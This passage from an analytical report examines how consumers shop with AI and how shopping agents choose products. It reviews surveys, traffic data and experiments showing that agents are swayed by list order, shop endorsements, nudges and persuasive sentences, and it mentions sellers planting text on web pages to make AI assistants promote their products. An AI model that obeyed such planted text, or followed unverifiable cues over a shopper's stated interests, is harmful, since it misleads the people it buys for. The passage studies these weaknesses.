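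Growth in coding as a whole is a strong rival explanation for the rise in database numbers. Supabase said in June that database launches had grown 600% in a year, which would make them seven times the previous year's total. If AI tools launched 60% of them, the other 40% alone came to nearly three times that total. People may have made many of those with help from AI that Supabase could not detect, but much of the growth would still come from more people building more software, whether a person or an agent picked the database. Growth in coding alone would not raise the agents' share at Neon from 0.1% to 80%, though Replit's decision to use Neon might.

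### What carries over to consumer goods

A database for a prototype, like printer paper, meets all three of Abdollahpouri and colleagues' conditions for delegation. A showerhead meets them only in part. An agent can check the price and pipe size but cannot feel the water pressure, so it has to rely on sellers' descriptions and on reviews that people write for their own reasons. If it chooses badly, the buyer has to send the showerhead back.

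Even with software, a quick test reveals only part of a product's quality. An email service may pass a test, but its messages may still end up in spam folders months later. Amplifying thinks a home-made cache is fine, but advises developers to take a second look at a home-made login system. Consumer goods have more qualities that show up only with time, such as whether a showerhead starts to leak after a year.

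Makers of small software tools now have to compete with an agent's ability to write a replacement in minutes, but showerhead suppliers do not. It is also easier to tell whether an agent has led to a showerhead sale, because the customer pays when ordering. Most databases start out free, and any payment comes later.

The commercial arrangements around the agent are more likely to carry over to shopping. Replit's partnership with Neon settled the choice of database before any user typed a request, and a company that runs a shopping agent could settle the choice of shops in the same way. An obstacle at sign-up kept Supabase out of the invoicing app, and a shop whose website blocks agents would similarly lose orders. The results for Statsig and Bun also raise the question of whether shopping agents would favour products in which the agents' makers have a stake.

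## How do people shop with AI, and how many let it buy?

Most recent surveys find that around half of shoppers have used AI to help them shop, but that no more than a quarter would trust it to pay. Links from AI assistants bring retailers less than 1% of their web traffic, and retailers describe the sales that agents complete as small.

These figures cover three behaviours. A shopper may ask ChatGPT which showerheads fit an old pipe and never click on anything in the answer, follow a link in the answer to a shop and buy there, or tell an agent to place the order. There are plenty of surveys about asking AI for advice and good traffic data on visits to shops from AI answers, but very little evidence about purchases made by agents.

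### Asking an AI about products

Fifty-four percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, and 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, according to the Fortune article *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). The article also cites an October poll of more than 1,000 American adults by Morning Consult for Visa. In that poll, 54% were comfortable with AI suggesting gift ideas, a figure that can include people who have never tried it, according to *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (Money Talks News, 2026).

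Other surveys also put past use at about half. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that 48% of online shoppers used AI to research their latest purchase. Three in ten used ChatGPT or another OpenAI tool, and 22% used a shop's own assistant. PYMNTS, the payments publisher that ran the study with Visa's subsidiary, reports in *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* that the sample was 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, surveyed 1,018 online shoppers in July with Bizrate Insights and found that 40% were already using AI to support shopping decisions.

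Estimates vary more when surveys differ in country and question. YouGov surveyed 14,764 consumers in 14 Asia-Pacific markets, and 74% said they used AI to shop, according to Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop* (2026). *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 58% of American consumers were open to AI-assisted shopping but only 6% had tried it. Someone who reads the AI summary above a page of search results could reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether they use AI to shop.

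Company logs avoid this problem, though each covers only one service. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies Wendao, the assistant inside Ctrip, China's largest online travel site. Of the 31 million people who logged in during two weeks of July 2025, 6.1% had ever started a chat with it.

Surveys of holiday plans disagree even more. The marketing company Impact found that 69% of American consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, according to EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026). YouGov's figure for Black Friday and Cyber Monday was 34% of holiday shoppers, according to NewsRadio 1360 KKTX's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026). In a Bank of America survey, 72% said they did not plan to use AI tools for holiday shopping, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Tech companies want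 AI to shop for you*.

The surveys disagree partly because some questions are easier to say yes to than others. In Visa's October poll, 61% were comfortable letting AI compare prices, but only 17% of Bank of America's respondents planned to use it for that. Sponsors also have a stake in the results. Visa wants to process agents' payments, and high figures for AI use help it argue that there will be payments to process.

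Bank of America asked its question the same way two years in a row, so its survey is the best of these for judging direction. The share of respondents with no plans to use AI rose from 49% in 2025 to 72% in 2026. Of those with no plans to use it, 42% gave personal or ethical reasons, 37% said AI takes away the personal side of giving, and 26% did not trust its recommendations. These are mostly objections to letting AI choose presents, and they may not apply to products like showerheads. The bank has no data on whether respondents actually used AI less.

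### Arriving at a shop from an AI

Traffic from AI services to American shops has kept rising. Adobe, whose analytics software many retailers use, counts a visit as AI traffic when someone reaches a shop by clicking a link in an AI service. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that this traffic was 91% higher on Cyber Monday 2026 (30 November) than a year earlier, and 1,373% higher than two years earlier. Adobe's growth figure for the whole 2025 holiday season was 693%. Wahba gives 393% for the first quarter of 2026, from a small base.

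Wahba reports that the consulting firm Bain analysed data from the traffic tracker Similarweb in November 2026 and found that AI assistants still accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a shop gets a million visits every Cyber Monday, and that AI's share in 2026 was 0.9%, just inside Bain's limit. Working backwards from Adobe's growth rates gives the earlier years:

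| Cyber Monday | Visits from AI | AI's share of visits | Growth on the year | Extra AI visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 610 | 0.06% | | |
| 2025 | about 4,710 | 0.47% | about 670% | about 4,100 |
| 2026 | 9,000 | 0.9% | 91% | about 4,290 |

AI traffic grew nearly fifteenfold in two years but still made up only 9,000 of the million visits. The pattern in the last column does not depend on the share assumed for 2026. AI links added about as many visits in 2026 as in 2025, so growth was no longer compounding, and the fall in the growth rate from 670% to 91% mostly reflects a larger base. Adobe forecast in September that AI traffic would rise 130% in the 2026 season, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%*. Growth on Cyber Monday was lower than that, but one day may not represent the whole season.

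Visitors who follow AI links are also more valuable. On Cyber Monday 2026, their visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. If three in every hundred other visits led to a sale, about five in every hundred AI visits would have. Adobe also reports that AI visits brought in 103% more revenue on average. Together, these figures imply that orders from AI visitors were about 18% larger, so most of the extra revenue came from a larger share of visits ending in a purchase.

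In the example above, 0.9% of visits at 2.03 times the revenue per visit would make up about 1.8% of sales. By comparison, Adobe credits social media with 4.5% of Cyber Monday revenue and paid search with 31.5%.

Visitors who came from AI chats stayed 94% longer than others and viewed 47% more pages, even though they may already have compared products in the chat. They seem to have been seriously shopping that day, and such people buy more often however they arrive. Adobe compares them with everyone who came from elsewhere, including people who tapped a social media advert out of curiosity.

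Shoppers spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday, up 11.1%. PYMNTS's survey report *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that shoppers who had used AI for all or most of their purchases that day expected to spend 46% more than average. Like Adobe's comparison, this one is between different kinds of shopper.

### What happens after the answer

Counting clicks on AI links misses people who ask an AI and then reach the shop another way. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, measured how common this is using a panel of people in two English-speaking countries who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. They mainly studied July to October 2026 and repeated the core analysis on February to June.

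Iannelli and Ai looked for AI answers that named one of twenty large retailers, then tracked what each person did in the next 24 hours. Their main group was people who had not visited the store in the previous week and had not mentioned it themselves. They compared each person's behaviour with their own visits to that store two, three and four weeks earlier.

Of every 100 answers that named a specific product at a store, 2.07 were followed by a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in the earlier weeks. On days when shoppers opened any product page at the store, they opened one for a product in their own answer 44% of the time. When the researchers swapped in a similar answer given to somebody else, the match fell to 1.5%. So the answers seem to direct people to particular products, though most are not followed by a visit.

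After an assistant recommended a store or product, 89% of visits to the store showed no sign that the visitor had clicked the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. People often typed in the name of the product they had just read about, and half of first visits after a specific recommendation came within 19 minutes. A shop would record many of these visits as ordinary search visits, which makes it harder to tell which channel deserves credit for a sale.

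Some of those visits would have happened anyway. Of the extra visits, about a fifth came through the link. If that held for all of retail, AI would influence about five times as many visits as link counts show, or roughly 5% of visits at most. This is a rough guess, because the study covers twenty large stores and two countries.

Some people in the study may have already intended to buy the product when they asked about it, although few had viewed it in the previous week. Iannelli and Ai had data on visits but not purchases, and they did not publish the size of the panel. They work for Scrunch AI, which sells brands help with how AI services present them, so a finding that shops underestimate AI suits their employer. Still, their comparisons are careful, and the results held up in the earlier period.

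Kaiser and Schulze's work on ChatGPT and online retailers, which Iannelli and Ai cite, measures only sessions with a ChatGPT referral. Such data can be used to compare people who click with visitors from other channels, but they leave out shoppers who read an answer and then search for the product by name.

AI's effect on search depends on the measure. Iannelli and Ai cite a Pew Research Center finding that people click on search results less often when an AI summary appears. In Iannelli and Ai's own data, though, people ran about as many searches as usual on the day they got a recommendation: the estimate was a 3% rise, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 6%. Search visits to the recommended stores nearly doubled, from 56 to 110 per 1,000 answers.

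These findings are compatible because an AI summary can reduce the clicks from each search without reducing the number of searches. The sites most likely to lose visits are those whose information the AI has already passed on, such as the publisher of an article on the best showerheads. Shops are less exposed because a shopper still has to visit one to buy a showerhead. A study of twenty large retailers cannot show what publishers lose, or what happens to small shops that the assistant never names.

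### Letting an AI complete the purchase

The 23% figure for trusting AI with transactions comes from a survey that the Harris Poll ran for Visa from 26 to 28 May 2026. It covered 2,065 American adults, of whom between 1,028 and 1,034 answered the payment question for each brand (Visa, *Consumer Trust is Accelerating the Path to Agentic Commerce*). *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that 72% of the full sample had used an AI assistant for some purpose.

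The survey also found that 61% would trust Visa to manage payments by agents. That result is good for Visa, and it compares trust in a familiar company with trust in a whole category of technology. People may trust Visa to refund a bad charge without wanting an agent to spend their money.

Other surveys also find that more people are open to shopping with AI than to letting it pay. Visa Acceptance Solutions reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, while fewer than four in ten would let it use their saved details. According to PYMNTS's *AI Has Won the Shopping Trip. Not the Wallet* (2026), half of consumers have made a purchase with AI's help, but only 14% would trust an AI app to hold their payment card. The first figure can include people who only asked AI a question before buying, so it does not measure how many let an agent buy for them.

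None of these percentages is a forecast of how many people will delegate. A shopper could refuse to let software pay while relying heavily on it to choose. Users of ChatGPT Wallet, for example, can let the agent choose but must still approve every payment. The Harris survey predates the wallet by more than five months, so most respondents were judging something they had never seen. Visa's principal American economist, Michael Brown, told USA Today that people were once just as hesitant about banking online. The analogy is reasonable, but he chose a technology that people did come to trust.

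Actual purchases by agents are much harder to find. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November 2026 that shopping by agent accounted for only a small amount of the retailer's sales, and Michael Bender of the department-store chain Kohl's also called agent shopping small, Wahba reports. Neither gave a number. Many of the agents that Visa tested in the autumn misunderstood what the shopper wanted, which is another reason for caution.

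Retailers may not know the true figure. Only 23% of merchants can tell AI-driven traffic from human traffic, according to Visa Acceptance Solutions, and PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes the same difficulty in December. An agent that fills in a shop's ordinary checkout with its owner's card can look like any other customer.

### Does chatting help people choose?

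People who use shopping assistants seldom stop using ordinary search. On Ctrip, people went back and forth between the assistant, Wendao, and the hotel search in 53% of the trips where they used both. The largest share of requests to Wendao, 42%, was about attractions, which are hard to describe in a search box. Yan and colleagues conclude that the assistant complements search.

In 42% of all trips that involved Wendao, people used only the chat and ran no hotel search. Only 18% of those trips ended in an order, compared with 43% of trips where people alternated between chat and search. Chat may have replaced search in the chat-only trips, but many of those users may have been asking an idle question about a city.

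Allu and Kagan compared AI chat with ordinary search in an experiment. They asked 362 people from New York and New Jersey to find the event they would most like to attend from a list of about 4,000 live events taken from Ticketmaster. They randomly gave each person ordinary filters for date and type, an AI chat window, or both. Afterwards, each person chose repeatedly between a ticket to their event and different amounts of cash up to $50. One in twenty received what they had picked in one of those choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

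| Interface | People | Average value of chosen event | Minutes spent searching | Satisfaction with event, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters only | 104 | $27.93 | 2.75 | 5.88 |
| Chat only | 156 | $24.97 | 3.57 | 5.32 |
| Filters and chat | 102 | $30.44 | 2.91 | 6.04 |

People with only a chat window took longer and were less satisfied than people with only filters or with both tools. They also valued their event less than people with both tools, but the difference in value between the chat-only and filters-only groups could be due to chance. Adding chat to filters made no reliable difference on any of these measures.

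The chat users' messages suggest why. With no menu in view, they guessed what was on offer and often searched for kinds of event that weren't listed. They also put their effort into writing requests and tended to pick something near the top of the results. People who wanted a particular artist or team did just as well with chat, but those browsing for ideas did worse. Many Ctrip users also wanted ideas from Wendao, but they could always return to the normal search page.

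Allu and Kagan found that results did not depend on which of three OpenAI models wrote the replies, the newest being GPT-5.4. But the models only worded the replies, and the same retrieval system picked the events for all three. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an agent that asks questions, searches several times and checks dates against a calendar. It is better evidence against replacing a shop's filters with a chat box.

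### Do assistants make people buy more?

Retailers' own figures suggest that shoppers who use AI assistants spend much more. Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business, according to the consulting firm Kearney. Walmart reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. Wahba cites both figures as signs of promise.

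Walmart's figure could arise even if Sparky had no effect, because customers who already spend more may be more likely to use it. For example, if 20 of 100 customers typically spend $100 an order and the other 80 spend $50, the average is $60. If 13 of the big spenders and 8 of the others try the assistant, and nobody changes what they buy, the 21 users spend an average of about $81, 35% more than the average customer.

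The kind of purchase can have the same effect. Someone may ask the assistant for advice about a television but not about milk, so orders that involve the assistant will be larger even when the same person places both.

People who had used Ctrip's AI assistant, Wendao, spent 797 minutes logged in over the period studied, compared with 355 for those who had not, and ran 150 searches compared with 67. Yan and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to the assistant, since heavy users see its button more often and so have more chances to try it.

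Amazon's claim is stronger in principle, because "incremental" sales are those that would not have happened otherwise. Measuring them requires a good estimate of what the same customers would have bought without the assistant. Amazon gives the $12 billion figure without that comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from shoppers who would have bought anyway.

A randomised trial solves this problem by assigning the tool at random, so the two groups start out alike and a later difference in sales can be attributed to the tool. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven such trials. A large cross-border shopping platform ran them between September 2023 and June 2024, on samples ranging from tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products. The platform added generative AI to customer questions, search, product descriptions,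 advertising and other tasks. One of the researchers worked for the company and two consulted for it.

The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase. The largest increase came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, where the comparison group had nobody to ask. Better handling of search queries and AI-written product descriptions each raised sales by about 2% to 3%. Across the four uses that raised sales, Fang and colleagues estimate a gain of about $5 per consumer a year. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, which suggests that people did not regret most of the extra purchases.

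These trials make Amazon's 2% look plausible in size, though they tested older models on a different platform. They give little reason to think Sparky caused Walmart's 35%, because AI in the trials led more people to buy but hardly changed the average value of a basket.

The gains were also largest among newer, less active and lower-spending customers. On Ctrip, mainly the site's heavier users opened the assistant, so comparing people who used it with people who didn't may give most weight to the customers AI affects least.

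## What do AI agents choose, and what sways them?

AI shopping agents follow explicit instructions well, but they are worse at finding out what the shopper has left unsaid. When they have to guess, details of the page influence them. In experiments they prefer cheap, well-rated products, as a careful person would. They also favour products near the top of the page and products that the shop or seller praises, though how much varies by model.

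### Finding out what the shopper wants

Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models from 12 companies on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. In one task, a customer asks for help choosing a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The customer also has a budget, wants a picture format that suits the family's videos and plans to play games, but the AI must find this out through conversation. The AI passes only if it uncovers every requirement and then makes the right decision, which may be to buy nothing.

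In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), the models passed 57.2% of their attempts. A Gemini agent and Meta's Muse tied for first with 82%, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The weakest model passed 29%.

The AI bought a product in 54% of the failed attempts, or about 23% of all attempts, and bought nothing in the rest. Some of those purchases could still have been right for the shopper, because the pass rule is strict and an AI that chose the best television by guessing would have failed. The 43% failure rate is therefore not the share of shoppers who would have ended up with the wrong product.

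Each model tried every task three times, and it passed all three attempts only 34.2% of the time. If a model either could or couldn't handle a given task, that figure would match the 57% pass rate for single attempts. Many of the passes therefore depended on how the particular conversation went, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hand over a purchase without checking on it.

Many failures occurred because the AI didn't ask relevant questions. Wahba gives the example of whether a television works with a games console. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of attempts, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, since uncovering the requirements is half of what it takes to pass.

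The customer in these conversations was another AI. A real person might mention the games console without being asked, or lose patience after the fourth question. Visa lets the public try the test, but its announcement gives no pass rate for people, so it is hard to say how well a human shop assistant would have done.

The test stops before checkout, though Visa plans to add checkout and payment later. The announcement presents Visa's own agent payment tools as an answer to shoppers' low trust in AI, but safer payments would not have fixed any of these failures.

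### A shop built for experiments

An agent that doesn't know about the games console still has to pick a television based on what it sees. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* studied this choice with ACES, a mock online shop in which the researchers controlled everything on the page. The shop sold eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and showed eight real Amazon listings for each in two rows of four. The researchers gave an AI model a screenshot and told it to act as a personal shopping assistant for someone with no particular requirements. The model then put one product in the basket.

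The newest models almost never went wrong when given clear instructions, such as to stay within $25, find the pink mousepad or buy a particular brand. Models did worse when they had to find a small advantage on their own. When seven listings were identical and the eighth was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o missed the bargain 26% of the time and GPT-4.1 9% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it 1% of the time or less. When the eighth listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it 29% of the time. Some models missed the difference, while others detected it but dismissed it as a display error or chose the "standard" price.

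For the main experiment, the researchers created 500 versions of each page. In every version they shuffled the eight products and randomly changed each one's price, rating and number of reviews. They also randomly chose one to four products to label "Sponsored", one to label "Overall Pick", and another to carry a warning that only a few were left. Because these changes were random, any consistent effect on the agent's choices must come from the change itself and not from the product's quality.

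The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered. They gave each product a score, U, which adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is its share of the total after raising *e* to the power of each score:

P(*j*) = *e*^U(*j*) ÷ [*e*^U(1) + *e*^U(2) + … + *e*^U(8)]

For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" label had a weight of −0.248, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by *e*^−0.248, or 0.78. A product the agent picks 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and the label lowers them to 0.087, a probability of 8.0%. The table applies the same calculation to the other weights, always starting from a 10% chance.

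| Change to a product that starts at 10% | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Gets the "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
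| Gets the "only a few left" label | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The scarcity label had no reliable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1, so those two figures could be due to chance. The response to price is about as strong as researchers usually find when people choose between brands.

The agents' response to ratings is harder to defend. If Claude Sonnet 4 were equally likely to buy a $60 showerhead or a competing one, these estimates imply that raising the $60 showerhead's rating by 0.1 stars would let its seller charge about $81 without losing sales. With GPT-4.1, the seller could charge about $100. A human shopper would rarely pay $40 more for a showerhead rated 4.6 stars instead of 4.5. The larger price equivalents are rough, because few prices in the experiment changed that much.

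Sellers who buy sponsored listings pay for a better position and get the label along with it. The label alone reduces a product's sales, but the better position can more than make up for that. Together, the two effects imply that moving a product from the bottom row to the top row and labeling it "Sponsored" raises its chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.8% with Claude, 19.8% with GPT-4.1 and only 10.8% with Gemini. Sponsored listings can therefore still work when no person sees the page, if the agent reads the products in the shop's order.

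The shop's "Overall Pick" endorsement more than quadrupled the chance that Gemini would choose a product. An agent has some reason to trust the endorsement if the shop awards it honestly, but the shop also earns commission on what it sells.

### Order still matters without a web page

An agent that exchanges structured messages with a shop sees no page layout. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested this case by replacing the screenshot with a plain list of product records. In one sample, a toothpaste has a title, a price of $12.96, a rating of 4.7, 47,933 reviews, and true-or-false entries for "sponsored", "overall pick" and scarcity. The models still favoured certain positions in the list, usually the first, though Gemini preferred the third. They also still favoured products marked "overall pick" and penalised sponsored ones. Protocols for agent shopping would remove the buttons and pictures,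 but whoever sorts the list would keep much of the influence over what agents choose.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to put price first worked much better. A 10% price cut then raised a product's odds of selection by 81% with Claude, 101% with Gemini and 165% with GPT-4.1, and the "Overall Pick" label gave a much smaller advantage. Some preference for position remained. Shoppers can protect against labels by saying what matters to them, but not easily against the order of the list.

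### One model's bestseller

The researchers also ran 1,000 choices per category, changing only the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Some staplers, including Amazon's own brand, never sold.

Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one during the study, so the researchers could compare the two on the same products. The most popular office lamp changed from one brand to another. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, and a Kenmore washing machine's fell by 26. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the final version favoured the top. To the makers of these products, the update would have looked like a sudden change in customers' tastes.

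These shares exaggerate how far real purchases would concentrate, because every simulated customer gave the same vague request. Real shoppers state budgets and colours, and their assistants may remember past purchases. The instability is more likely to carry over to real purchases, because when a company updates its model, the model's guesses change for everyone who uses it.

### Are agents easier to nudge than people?

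A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options or changing much about what they cost. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nudges on 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to the basket. Before a page reached the agent, the researchers could insert a line below the product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that it was the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. They used 50 pairs of similar products and ten such lines.

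They also gave the same choices to 30 people, who made 50 decisions each. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for four of the models.

| Who chose | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge when price and rating are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
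| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |

Averaged across all the advantages, including which product the chooser saw first, people's choices shifted by about 7 points and the models' by 13 to 31. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more biased than people. But the figures for ratings and prices aren't enough to establish this, because an agent that knows only that a shopper wants a good product has reason to take the cheaper or better-rated one. The 30 people may have cared about the look of a product or had a brand in mind. Cherep and colleagues reply that customer ratings are a poor guide to a product's measured quality, so treating a small difference in ratings as decisive is still a mistake.

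The nudge column is the better test, and the models differ widely there. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more than three times as strongly as people did. GPT-5 and o3 were close to the human figure when products differed in price and rating, but when the researchers made those equal, a nudge moved both models by about 50 points. The 30 people never chose between products with equal prices and ratings, so nobody knows how they would have compared.

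Some of the ten lines also gave the agent good reasons to choose a product. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had the second-largest effect, after the Wirecutter line, and it is reasonable to prefer two showerheads for the price of one. Free shipping is also a real benefit. The best-seller line, which had the third-largest effect, is closer to pure persuasion.

The agents' choices depended heavily on what they were told about the user. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the expert nudges lost nearly all their effect. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed them almost every time, whatever the price. Agents could thus treat a mild preference as a strict rule, which is a risk for a shopper who mentions in passing that they like expert reviews.

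### What newer models do

The newest model in that study, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested six later models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. In a simulated grocery shop, 3,600 agents each chose one product from each of six categories, making 21,600 choices. In one version of the shop, one product was already selected when the page opened. In another, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers switched which product was the nudge's target, so without a nudge, agents would pick the target about half the time on average.

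The models chose the preselected product about 92% of the time and the labelled product about 96% of the time. Both nudges worked on all six models, and more strongly than they had on people in the earlier experiment that Halimeh and colleagues copied.

They also compared agents that acted at once with agents set to reason at length before acting. Reasoning reduced how often agents kept the preselected product, from 92% to 86% on average. The drop was largest in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept it 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with reasoning, about the rate expected by chance. But reasoning strengthened the pull of the satisfaction label, from 96% to 98% on average and from 91% to 99% in GPT-5.4-mini.

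An agent that thinks longer gives more weight to whatever looks like evidence. A preselected box gives no information about the product, so it makes sense that reasoning can overcome it. A customer satisfaction label is relevant, and a careful buyer with no other information might also rely on it. The danger is that the label may be false, and the agents in this shop could not check it.

Nudges therefore still sway newer models, at least in simple shops. But these results show only how many agents took the nudged product, not how much worse a deal an agent would accept to get it.

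### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured that directly. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications and added one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth. Across all conditions they ran 113,472 trials on seven models. These are some of the results for headphones:

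| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" for the rival | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

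On a $60 showerhead, 12.9% is nearly $8. The pattern matters more than the exact percentages, because the study mainly used GPT-4o, which is now old. The percentages also vary between product pairs, and by up to eight points with the wording of the instruction.

Counting choices alone would have hidden most of these differences. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the headphones with the 10,000-customer claim in every trial, and those with a bland factual sentence nearly as often. The bland sentence stopped working once the price rose by 2%. An agent may follow almost any hint when nothing else separates two products, so weak influences as well as strong ones can produce very high shares like those in the grocery experiment.

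Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a buyer who believes that experts recommend a product may well pay more for it. When Buecheler and colleagues put the "audio experts" sentence on a coffee machine, the sentence's value to GPT-4o fell from about 20% to 2%. Claude Sonnet avoided products with the scarcity claim, picking them in only 19% of trials at equal prices.

The last row of the table shows the clearest case of bias because both sentences state the same fact. GPT-4o would accept a price more than 20% higher for the cheerful version. Llama showed no preference, so not all language models have this weakness.

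### Rewriting products for AI readers

If one sentence can be worth 20% of the price, sellers have a strong incentive to look for the right sentence. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation, the older practice of writing web pages to rank well in search engines. Companies such as Profound already sell GEO services.

The ACES researchers tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product's title. They picked one product at random in each category and gave GPT-4.1 the product's features, a picture of the page and each rival's sales to the AI buyers. They asked it to improve the title without making up features, then reran the same 200 shopping trips with the new title. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

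Those averages come from a few large gains. In three-quarters of the combinations of product and model, the new title made no reliable difference. In the others, the gains ran from 9 to nearly 24 points. For example, the share of a desk mat from the brand Aothia rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. The old title was long and repetitive. The new one was shorter, put the material, non-slip surface and waterproofing near the front, and added the word "Large", although the measurements had not changed. With Gemini as the buyer, the same title gained only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

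A shorter title that puts the useful facts first also helps people, so some of these gains may reflect better information. But the mat itself had not improved, and its extra sales came at the expense of rivals such as Amazon's own mousepad.

Buecheler and colleagues found a smaller effect from wording alone. They had a model write twelve truthful versions of one headphone description, all with the same facts and sales claims, and the price premium that GPT-4o would accept ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. The choice of claim mattered more. They tested nine claims on five pairs of headphones, and when they retested the best one, it beat the average claim by 13.3 percentage points.

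A seller can copy this method without understanding why it works. The seller can run thousands of trials on an AI model in an afternoon, while testing a sentence on people takes weeks and many customers. The advantage may not last, because a model update can change what works and rivals can run the same tests.

Neither study tested several sellers optimising at once. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research on a more hostile practice, in which sellers planted text on web pages to make AI search assistants promote their products and discredit competitors. As more sellers did it, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

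### Careful shoppers or easy targets?

Some people expect agents to be ideal customers for good products, because agents can compare every listing on a page without tiring, and those that read only text aren't swayed by pictures. The experiments support part of this. Agents respond to price and ratings, obey a budget, mark down sponsored products and mostly ignore claims that stock is running out. Display adverts would probably do little to sway such an agent, although an AI company can still show adverts to the person in the chat.

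The other view is that agents are buyers with new weaknesses, which sellers and shops can exploit at scale. This view fits the experiments better when the shopper's request is vague. The agents ignored some kinds of marketing and overreacted to others, especially claims that sounded like evidence of quality. Such claims cost a seller almost nothing to write, and an agent that reads only the listing cannot verify them.

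People have biases too, but these vary from person to person. One shopper distrusts best-seller claims and another always scrolls to the bottom of the page, so no single trick works on everyone. But everyone who uses the same assistant relies on the same underlying model, so a seller who finds a sentence that works on it can win them all over at once. A shop can do the same by changing the order in which it lists products.

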